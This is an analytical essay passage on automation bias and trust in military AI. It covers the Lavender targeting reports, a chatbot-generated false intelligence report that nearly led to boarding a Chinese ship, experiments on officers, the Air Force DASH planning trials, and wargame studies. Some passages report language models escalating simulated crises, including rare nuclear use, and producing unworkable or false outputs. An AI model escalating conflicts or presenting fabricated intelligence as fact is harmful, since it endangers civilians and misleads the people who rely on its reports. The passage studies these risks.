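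These cases can't show whether officers generally trust machines too much, because they are famous for ending in disaster or near-disaster. Few histories cover the times when an officer was right to trust a machine. To estimate how often officers go wrong, a researcher would need to know how often the advice was right or wrong and what the officers did each time.

All three cases also concern warning or identification, which are easier to check than a campaign plan. An officer who approves a bad plan may have had no clear evidence against it, so it is hard to tell whether she showed automation bias.

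Some indirect evidence suggests that people can be too trusting at the strategic level. Schneider's *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes a wargame in which players were on the brink of a nuclear war with no good way out. They were then given a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and told that the extent and duration of its effects were unclear. Players wished the uncertainty away and used it, especially those who knew little about nuclear strategy. They were overconfident about a weapon rather than a machine's advice, but a leader with no good options might be just as eager to believe software that offers her one.

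### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account of Lavender in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking their sex would have cleared very few of them.

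The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine every target independently. Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. In December 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the army had at first required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, then only one during the war. Even the looser rule required more than checking the target's sex. But the *Post* quoted a soldier who said some units attacked without any corroboration. Practice may have differed between units, and without the military's records outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second check was.

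### A Chinese ship and an Iranian school

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN that September, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays the details from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.

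Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the error. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, and the Pentagon did not comment. The account comes from unnamed sources, and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently confirm it.

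If the account is right, only the analyst knowingly trusted a machine. The officers who prepared the boarding trusted a document in a familiar format, one that normally means a trained person has weighed the evidence. They couldn't allow for a chatbot's mistakes until they found out that one had been involved. In Skitka's experiment, by contrast, every student knew which messages came from the aid. A label on the report might have prompted the closer look much earlier.

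The analyst followed wrong advice, which officials rejected when they rechecked it. The case supports the fear that people defer too much to machines, but human review did catch the error, though very late. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid spread of AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and one source said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community.

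Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were quicker to trust the tools. Schneider also expects young personnel to push back less. But experience may offer little protection. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice from software made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow it. In a study of pilots, the more experienced were more prone to errors of omission.

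Much less is known about the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. At least 168 people died, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times reports that US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike, but that the Pentagon has not released their findings. Three senators have asked inspectors general to examine press reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated map data. No inquiry has publicly established that AI played any part, so the strike is not yet evidence about how far officers trust machines.

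### Bias or orders

Jovchevski and colleagues doubt that Lavender is an example of automation bias. Even a sceptical officer can't read a file in 20 seconds. They argue that if the officers had no time to verify a name, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system rather than from a bias in its users.

The orders mattered in other ways too. *+972*'s sources said that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Under such a rule, a strike on a correctly identified militant could kill 20 other people, however carefully officers checked Lavender's output. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the congressional commission that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian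 harm is acceptable, the machine is working within limits that people have set.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same officers ten minutes for each name, the full file and no quota. If they then caught most of the wrong names, the orders would be to blame. If they still approved wrong names with the contrary evidence open, they would be biased. Skitka's students had no quota and still obeyed false instructions, which gives some support to the psychological explanation. But they were working quickly with one hand on a joystick, so even the founding experiment doesn't fully separate bias from lack of time.

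The commanders who set the pace may also have trusted too much. According to *+972*, the army checked a sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers adopt the lists. If the commanders understood that about one name in ten was wrong, they decided how many misidentified people they were willing to attack. If they assumed that officers would catch the errors in 20 seconds per name, they trusted the human check too much.

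### What makes a human check real

Defenders of human control reply that a check can be real if the person has enough time and the authority to say no. Time depends partly on staffing. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. A team of 20 analysts working 12-hour days could do the quick check in a day and the thorough one in 26 days. An army that claims to have no time for the thorough check may mean that it won't wait 26 days or assign more people. More staff would not help a Patriot crew with a minute to decide, so somebody has to decide in advance when the crew should trust the software.

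The congressional hearing opened with an example of why the authority to act on one's own judgment matters, though no machine was involved. In Kirkuk in 2004, US Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. If Ellison's orders had required him to shoot at anyone firing a weapon, he could not have acted on the panic he saw.

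Adding people or warnings doesn't reliably improve checks on machine advice. In a 2000 follow-up study, Skitka and three co-authors found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Requiring a second signature on every strike order may therefore do very little to reduce errors.

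Kahn is more hopeful about armed forces than about most other organisations, because they control how their people train, test equipment and follow procedures. She also warns against insisting on human control everywhere. F/A-18 pilots are right to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the angle better than they would and correcting it makes a crash more likely. A staff that must recheck every fuel estimate will also have less attention left for the strike list.

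Officers need to know how often the software is wrong to decide where to defer to it. Feldstein asked the commission to what extent the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. According to Military Times, an inspector general's review in May 2026 found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm and had stopped funding a platform for the data. If nobody records which targets were wrong, an officer who approves a hundred of Maven's recommendations can't learn from the results whether she should have rejected ten of them.

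## What experiments on military personnel show

Much of the evidence that officers reject good advice or accept bad advice comes from students, clinicians and a few famous accidents. Few researchers have run experiments on military personnel, and those who have did not find a general distrust of machines. American officers and cadets trusted AI moderately, and their trust depended on what the researchers told them about it. Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from people rather than a machine, especially if a strike was likely to harm many civilians, but more detailed information removed this difference.

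Participants in these experiments rated descriptions of new technology, identified aircraft or decided whether to approve a strike. None had to accept or reject a machine's plan for a campaign. The results are therefore most informative about targeting and identification, and apply to strategy only by inference.

### What senior officers want from AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55, and the United States will choose future generals and admirals from this group. Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, thought they might distrust AI because armed forces tend to be cautious about technology that threatens their missions.

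Each officer read nine short descriptions of AI systems used in war and rated their trust in each system on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied in nine features, including what the system did, how precise it was, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Software set the level of each feature at random. This design, known as a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure the effect of each feature separately. For example, the most precise systems were no more likely than the others to spare civilians or stay under human control, so if officers trusted them more on average, precision was the reason.

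Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust). A neutral answer is 0.5, and each step on the original scale equals 0.25.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust | Average trust after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths go from the lowest level (0–2) to the highest | −0.31 | 0.47 |
| Precision goes from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | 0.70 |
| Control goes from shared to fully autonomous | −0.09 | 0.59 |
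| International regulation replaces no regulation | +0.09 | 0.67 |
| The system collects intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 | 0.68 |
| Contribution to the mission goes from medium to high | +0.05 | 0.67 |

For most features, average trust was between about 0.6 and 0.7, slightly above neutral. Only the highest level of civilian deaths lowered it to just below neutral, and this was also the only feature that changed trust by more than a full step on the original scale. Full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a step. Some factors that were expected to matter made no clear difference, including whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, and whether China or France also used it.

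The officers expressed mixed feelings in their written comments. "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," wrote one, who still accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. Another wanted precision above 95% from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable. A third would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. That condition weighs civilian lives against soldiers' lives, which is a matter of judgement rather than prediction.

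International and American regulation raised trust by about the same amount, so the officers seem to have cared more about whether the technology was supervised than about who supervised it. Lushenko suggests that outside approval may also protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong. If so, the survey's measure of trust in AI partly reflected officers' confidence that their careers would survive a mistake.

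Lushenko's conclusions about trust in AI for strategic decisions are an inference from his results. His scenario asked officers to imagine US Army forces using "a new AI-enabled military technology against a peer adversary" in a large war, and did not mention advice to a president or a theatre commander. He argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, since their job is to connect tactical operations to strategic aims, and he invites scholars who disagree to repeat the survey with an explicitly strategic scenario. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and four colleagues, who found that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College drew on largely the same factors when considering AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. That finding gives his argument some support, but his survey did not test whether officers who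 would trust a precise drone under international rules would also trust software that advised them to end a war.

The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect in the survey, but that effect may be the least relevant to advice. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Officers read in the descriptions how many civilians died before they answered. A weapon that kills 1,000 civilians every time is perfectly reliable, so an officer who rates it lower is objecting to the deaths, not doubting the machine. A commander reviewing a machine's plan, however, doesn't know how many people will die and must decide whether to believe the estimate. The effect of precision is better evidence of calibrated trust, since a more accurate system deserves more reliance.

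The officers answered consistently. When Lushenko showed them the same description before and after the nine main ones, their two ratings agreed 87% of the time. But they risked nothing by answering, and Lushenko acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

### Following wrong advice

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether people follow bad advice by giving some to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and had taken part in an identical experiment in 2022.

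Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy by checking its wing taper, wing tips and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds against the clock, with parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds they gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore in their final answer. The researchers varied three things about the recommendation at random:

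- It came from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst.
- The adviser had been through extensive testing and training for the task, or was still going through it.
- The recommendation was right or wrong.

In a ninth of the conditions, participants got no advice and couldn't change their answer.

Kahn and her co-authors looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The overall rates were lower, at 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, apparently because the totals include trials in which the AI was right.

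Both rates are far below the 65% of false instructions that Skitka's students obeyed. The order of events may explain much of the difference. The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of their answer. Skitka's students had no answer of their own to defend when the instruction appeared, and they were steering at the same time. An analyst using Maven is often closer to the students' position, since the yellow box is already around the vehicle when she first looks at it. The cadets' low rate is therefore encouraging mainly for headquarters that ask officers for their own view first. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission, such as missing a threat because the software gave no warning.

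The researchers think West Point's training probably contributed to the gap between the cadets and the civilians, but they say their design can't prove it. All cadets receive military training and an introduction to AI, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was human leadership alongside machines.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer her own answer to an adviser's, so switching is reasonable even if the adviser turns out to be wrong. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, along with age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, and still found that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the civilians'. However, five practice rounds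 are a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment may not remove its whole effect.

Every civilian took part in 2022 and every cadet in May 2025, so no adjustment of this kind can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of answering nearly three years later. Kahn and her co-authors reply that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first point is right about people's ability to do the task, but not necessarily about how readily they follow an AI. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot solve a hard problem or invent a source. Those experiences could have made civilians either more or less trusting of AI, so a new civilian sample might show a larger gap than the paper found, or no gap.

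The cadets volunteered for a very small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. All of them attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. More importantly for the question about officers, the cadets were students with no experience of command and a median of 12 minutes' experience with this adviser.

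### A little knowledge

The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the survey for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to test the idea that trust in AI does not rise steadily with knowledge. People who know nothing about AI may avoid it. Those who know a little may overrate both the technology and their own understanding of it, and those who know a lot should have learned where it fails.

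The results broadly fitted this pattern. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more background relied on it too much, and over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. If officers behave the same way, an armed force that gives everyone a short introduction to AI could lead some sceptics to trust it before they have learned to check its advice.

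The evidence does not fully support that worry. The survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course. Its measure of background depended heavily on whether people had heard about AI, had programming experience or had used things like translation apps. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the factual questions correctly, so the survey had few real experts for testing what happens at the top of the scale. In the later comparison with cadets, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. That result doesn't refute the pattern, because the model tested for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

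The survey is also the only one of these experiments to include people in China, and its Chinese participants were about 1,000 urban civilians. Horowitz and Kahn could reasonably ask civilians about a simple identification task, but the civilians' answers are weak evidence about officers of the People's Liberation Army, who have their own training, superiors and penalties for being wrong. The survey does not support claims that Chinese commanders would defer to machines more readily than American ones.

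### Refusing right advice

In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, which seems to show strong distrust. The researchers had predicted that military training would make cadets less averse to the AI's advice, but they found no difference between the groups. They also concluded that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

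These figures probably overstate how often participants rejected the AI's advice. The researchers counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. That definition includes a cadet who answers "enemy", learns that the AI gave the same answer and keeps hers, even though she has agreed with the AI. The paper describes a filter that should exclude such cases, but judging by the totals, they appear to have been counted.

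The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials. That is close to the expected number of trials with any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, which gives roughly 519 trials. The advice was right in about half of the 516 trials, or around 258. The researchers counted 229 of those as aversion, which is nearly nine in ten of them and 44% of all 516. Yet the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, right advice would have contradicted them only about 60 times, so they could have rejected it in at most about 12% of all trials. That limit would be higher if time pressure made them less accurate, but an aversion rate of 44% would require them to have been wrong most of the time.

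Even a real refusal does not necessarily mean that a cadet distrusts the machine. She may simply be confident in her own answer, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, and her confidence may be justified. If her errors and the AI's are independent, a cadet who is right 77% of the time should keep her answer when an AI that is right 70% of the time disagrees, but change it if the AI is right 85% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right only about half the time because the researchers chose its answers at random, so a cadet who always ignored it would have done much better than one who always followed it.

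The participants could not have known how poor the AI's advice was, and some had just read that the algorithm had been tested extensively. But their refusals can't be called a harmful bias, because following the advice more often would have lowered their scores.

### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

A better test of distrust is whether people treat a machine differently from a person who gives the same advice. The cadets changed their answers only slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. But they switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still being tested. The young civilians switched almost equally often in both cases.

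In the exercise, the cadets treated a machine's advice much like anyone else's, but their opinions about AI were less even-handed. Those who disagreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, whereas among the civilians those who agreed were ahead by nearly 27 points. The cadets were also more worried than the civilians about the dangers of AI, though they were more excited by it and less likely to find it sinister. Someone who had surveyed only their opinions might have concluded that they would discount a machine's advice.

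Israeli personnel did make a distinction. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who worked with a detailed replica of a real decision-support system for targeting, according to the abstract reproduced by the security writer Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that the researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or prefer human intelligence because they worried about the machine's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

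Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither his summary nor the study's abstract gives the size of the gap, and a gap of two percentage points would affect a targeting cell very differently from one of 30.

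The effect of the extra information suggests that many participants did not object to machines as such. A report from an intelligence officer implies that a trained person has looked at the evidence and is willing to stand behind it. A bare recommendation from software implies much less. Someone who has only the name of the source to go on may reasonably prefer the human, then lose that preference once she can see what the recommendation is based on. (Whether such explanations help officers tell right advice from wrong is a separate question, because an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.)

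### Why distrust shows up when the stakes are high

The cadets and the Israeli personnel may have behaved differently because the stakes differed. The aircraft exercise described no victims, whereas the targeting experiment told people how many civilians a strike might harm. Civilian deaths also had the largest effect on trust in Lushenko's survey. Brookings' *Trust but verify* cites a 2017 article in which Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that American soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. Those drones have remote human pilots, so the soldiers were not rejecting a machine's judgement. But like the Israeli participants, they cared more about having a person closely involved as the danger grew.

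Officers could show this pattern even if they trust machines no less when lives are at risk. Suppose an officer believes that human intelligence identifies targets correctly 90% of the time and that the software does so 85% of the time. She wants to be at least 70% sure before a strike on an empty field, so she approves it on either source. She wants to be at least 88% sure before a strike beside an apartment block, so she approves it only if human intelligence identified the target. Her opinion of the software is the same in both cases.

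Her refusal is a mistake only if she is wrong about the software's accuracy. If the software is right 85% of the time and the analysts 90%, she has calibrated trust and a sensible rule. If the software is right 92% of the time, she has underrated it, and she will turn down some strikes that meet her own standard and approve others on weaker evidence. An experiment that compares approval rates for two sources can't distinguish these cases unless it also establishes each source's accuracy. The Israeli results therefore show a preference for human intelligence, which is algorithm aversion in the everyday sense, but they don't show that the preference would make a real targeting cell less accurate.

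### Aversion in surveys and deference in the field

The Israeli results seem to conflict with accounts of the war in Gaza. *Israel's Use of AI in Gaza May Be Setting a New Warfare Norm* (Serhan, 2024) describes Israeli officers telling reporters that they sometimes deferred to programs that suggested bombing targets. One of *+972*'s sources described spending about 20 seconds checking each name from Lavender. Either the officers' accounts or the experiment could be misleading, but both could also be accurate, because they concern different things.

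The experiment compared officers' responses to two sources, while the reports describe how often officers went along with one of them. Suppose officers approve 90% of the targets that human analysts nominate and 80% of those that software nominates. An experiment would find clear aversion to the software. But if the software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and the officers' refusals are unrelated to which ones are wrong, they will approve about 80 of the mistakes. An observer would rightly call that deference. The Israeli experiment's finding of no automation bias is limited in the same way. People who approve nearly everything from either source may not favour the machine but may still rely on it far more than its accuracy warrants.

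Even when officers are very sceptical of machine advice, most of the targets they approve can come from a machine if it generates far more of them than people do. To illustrate how these systems affect the pace of war, Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approved every target from the human process and rejected half of those from the machine, they would still approve about 9,100 machine targets, which would be 99% of all approved targets. Each officer could still truthfully tell a researcher that she trusts human intelligence more. Shereshevsky's comparison is hypothetical, and his own concern is that armed forces will strike many more targets than before without breaking the law.

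Conditions at work also differ from those in a survey. A participant can usually take as long as she likes over a hypothetical strike, and no superior asks why she has approved so few. Lushenko notes that senior officers may have to adopt AI if politicians and the military leadership tell them to, and that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. A major may doubt the software and still use it because her general wants it used. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if personnel are following standing procedures when they trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation, and testing individuals for bias would not reveal it. They don't examine Lavender in detail, but they think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds are probably incorrect, and say that its use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted.

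People may also be more careful when they know that researchers will read their answers. Israeli personnel had particular reason to be careful if they had followed the international criticism of Lavender. The experiment could then have measured what they thought a responsible officer ought to do. They may act on that view when they have time, but the experiment would be a poor guide to what they do on a night shift with a long list of targets to review.

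In experiments on aversion to machine advice, researchers also have to tell participants which advice comes from a machine. In a headquarters, that information can get lost, as it reportedly did before the attempt to board the Chinese ship. If officers then mistake the machine's advice for human intelligence, any preference they have for human intelligence makes them more likely to trust it.

People can also defer to a machine more than their stated opinion of it would suggest. Skitka's students thought their aid was less accurate than it was, yet they followed it when it was wrong. The war college officers rated technology that they never had to use, so their cautious answers don't rule out the same behaviour. Researchers could test for it by giving experienced officers a realistic workload and some recommendations known to be wrong, then counting how many of the wrong ones they approve.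 Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments on teams, which could also vary the instructions. One team could be told to follow the software unless it had a strong reason not to, and another to approve only what it had checked. The difference between their results would show how much of the deference came from the instructions.

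## How well machines advise in wargames and planning trials

A plan to seize an airfield can be good by three standards. It is feasible if the aircraft have the range, the weapons suit the targets and the tankers can arrive on time. It is a winning plan if it still works once the defenders react. It is wise policy if taking the airfield is worth the deaths and the risk of a wider war, compared with the government's other options, including doing nothing. A plan can meet one standard and fail another. Most of the evidence from planning trials concerns feasibility. Wargames come closer to testing whether a plan wins, but only under the rules their designers wrote.

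### The trial at Nellis

In September 2025 the US Air Force gave the same battle problems to people and to software at a Las Vegas site belonging to Nellis air base's Shadow Operations Center. This was the third trial in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Henley reports the official results in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were "viable and tactically valid". Human planners from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met the standard.

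Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes the problems set in the trial. They ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose home base was damaged, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Under pressure, the people forgot or misremembered some of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said the computer does not forget.

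According to War on the Rocks, "viable" here means roughly that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. Henley doesn't say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. If they knew, they could have been biased for or against the software.

The 97% is also the score of the best of seven tools, and Henley gives no scores for the other six. Reporting only the top score tends to overstate how good that tool is. If all seven tools were equally good, with 85% of their plans viable, and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. But this kind of luck explains only a few percentage points of the 49-point gap.

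The trial conditions probably explain more of the result. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most of them knew air operations, but they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked without their usual networks and data, which are classified. The participants planned badly when rushed through unfamiliar problems, but the trial doesn't show that a staff would do as badly at its normal work.

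The software had help that the people lacked. The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its program could use. The comparison of one minute with 19 leaves out this work, much of which somebody would have to repeat in a war each time the information changed.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the machine's outputs "were about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. This doesn't contradict the 97% figure, because a plan can pass a check on fuel and forces and still need an experienced planner to finish it. Nguyen had arrived sceptical, and her trust grew as she used the tools. Ohlund cautioned that none of them was ready for operational use.

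Even with these caveats, an officer who distrusted such software and refused to use it on a rushed and unfamiliar planning problem would probably end up with fewer workable plans, at least where somebody had prepared the data.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

The other trials in the series produced less striking results on quality. The fourth row of the table covers MASH, a follow-on trial that combined the three earlier tasks.

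| Trial | Task for the software | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Suggest what actions are possible against a target or other object | Teams with software decided seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially on par with people, but some options were unworkable |
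| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one operator | No viability figures reported |

The reports of unusable plans come from DASH 2. Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he described the errors as subtle, which makes them harder to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The official account, Henley's *Air Force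 experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be true, since the people's plans may have been wrong just as often.

People, however, are less likely to repeat the same mistake. Henley reports that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw must have caused at least two-thirds of that program's invalid recommendations. This matters to a commander who is reassured by having ten options. If each option has a 70% chance of being valid, the chance that all ten are invalid is about six in a million when their flaws are independent, but 30% when they all share the same flaw.

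The number of solutions also makes them difficult to check. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Even if an officer had only ten options and used all 16 minutes she had saved to check them, she would have about 96 seconds for each.

The developers had only two weeks to build their tools for DASH 2, so the tools' errors are weak evidence of how a mature product would perform. DASH 3 doesn't show that anyone has fixed the problem with cloud cover, because its simulation could not fully represent weather. The organisers instead announced the weather's effects themselves, for instance by closing an airfield.

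Practice may account for some of the improvement elsewhere in the series. In DASH 1, battle managers first worked alone and then faced similar scenarios with the software, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). They would probably have been somewhat quicker the second time anyway. The claim of five or six taskings in MASH has the same weakness. It comes from Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, which quotes a captain comparing his team's work with the software to its work without it a week earlier.

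DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis of the MASH data was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* covers a further DASH trial, which looked at workload and how well the services worked together. These later reports add little on whether the plans themselves improved.

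### Who plays the enemy?

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan. If each step went right 97% of the time and nobody corrected earlier mistakes, all 13 would go right only 67% of the time. Staffs do correct mistakes, so the true figure could be much higher, but that depends on having people or software that can spot them.

The published results from Nellis cover whether plans were viable, not how they fared against an opponent trying to defeat them. A route can be within range and have enough tankers but still pass through an area where the enemy has placed missiles.

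Staffs normally explore a plan by wargaming it, and the Air Force intends to use AI for both sides. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a November 2026 talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis. Niewood admitted that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate" into a wargame, even for the American side. He suggested that AI might help if developers could build personas of commanders and operators, and warned that adversaries may think differently from Americans.

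A simulated enemy is only useful if it behaves like the real one. If the same language model writes the plan and plays the opponent, a good result may mean only that the plan beats an opponent that behaves like the model. It is also hard to check how realistic the simulated enemy is, because China, the opponent that most concerns the Air Force, has not fought a major regional war recently.

### Language models in charge of countries

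Early experiments give some reason to doubt that personas will solve this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The first version had 107 human players and a later one had 214. Teams made two moves, choosing from 21 possible actions. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to simulate teams facing the same choices.

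Models and people agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models also differed from each other. The researchers described the players' backgrounds and preferences to the models, but these did not properly affect the simulated decisions. When a model wrote out a discussion among the players, they barely engaged with one another, unlike officers in a real headquarters, where an objection from the logistics officer can stop a plan.

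*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in wargames with no human players. In each game, a single model made the decisions for all eight fictional countries over 14 turns. The models were tested in three starting situations: an invasion, a cyberattack and a world with no initial conflict. All five escalated to some degree, even when the game started peacefully, and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

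These results made a reasonable case against letting the models of that time advise on crises unsupervised. They are weaker evidence that machines are more warlike than people. Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Lamparth and colleagues did, and Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes their models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. But nobody knows how the crisis would have turned out, so the difference alone can't show whether the models or the experts chose better.

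### Nuclear crises with newer models

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between three newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. In each game, the two players led invented superpowers loosely modelled on those of the Cold War, one with better technology and the other with a larger army.

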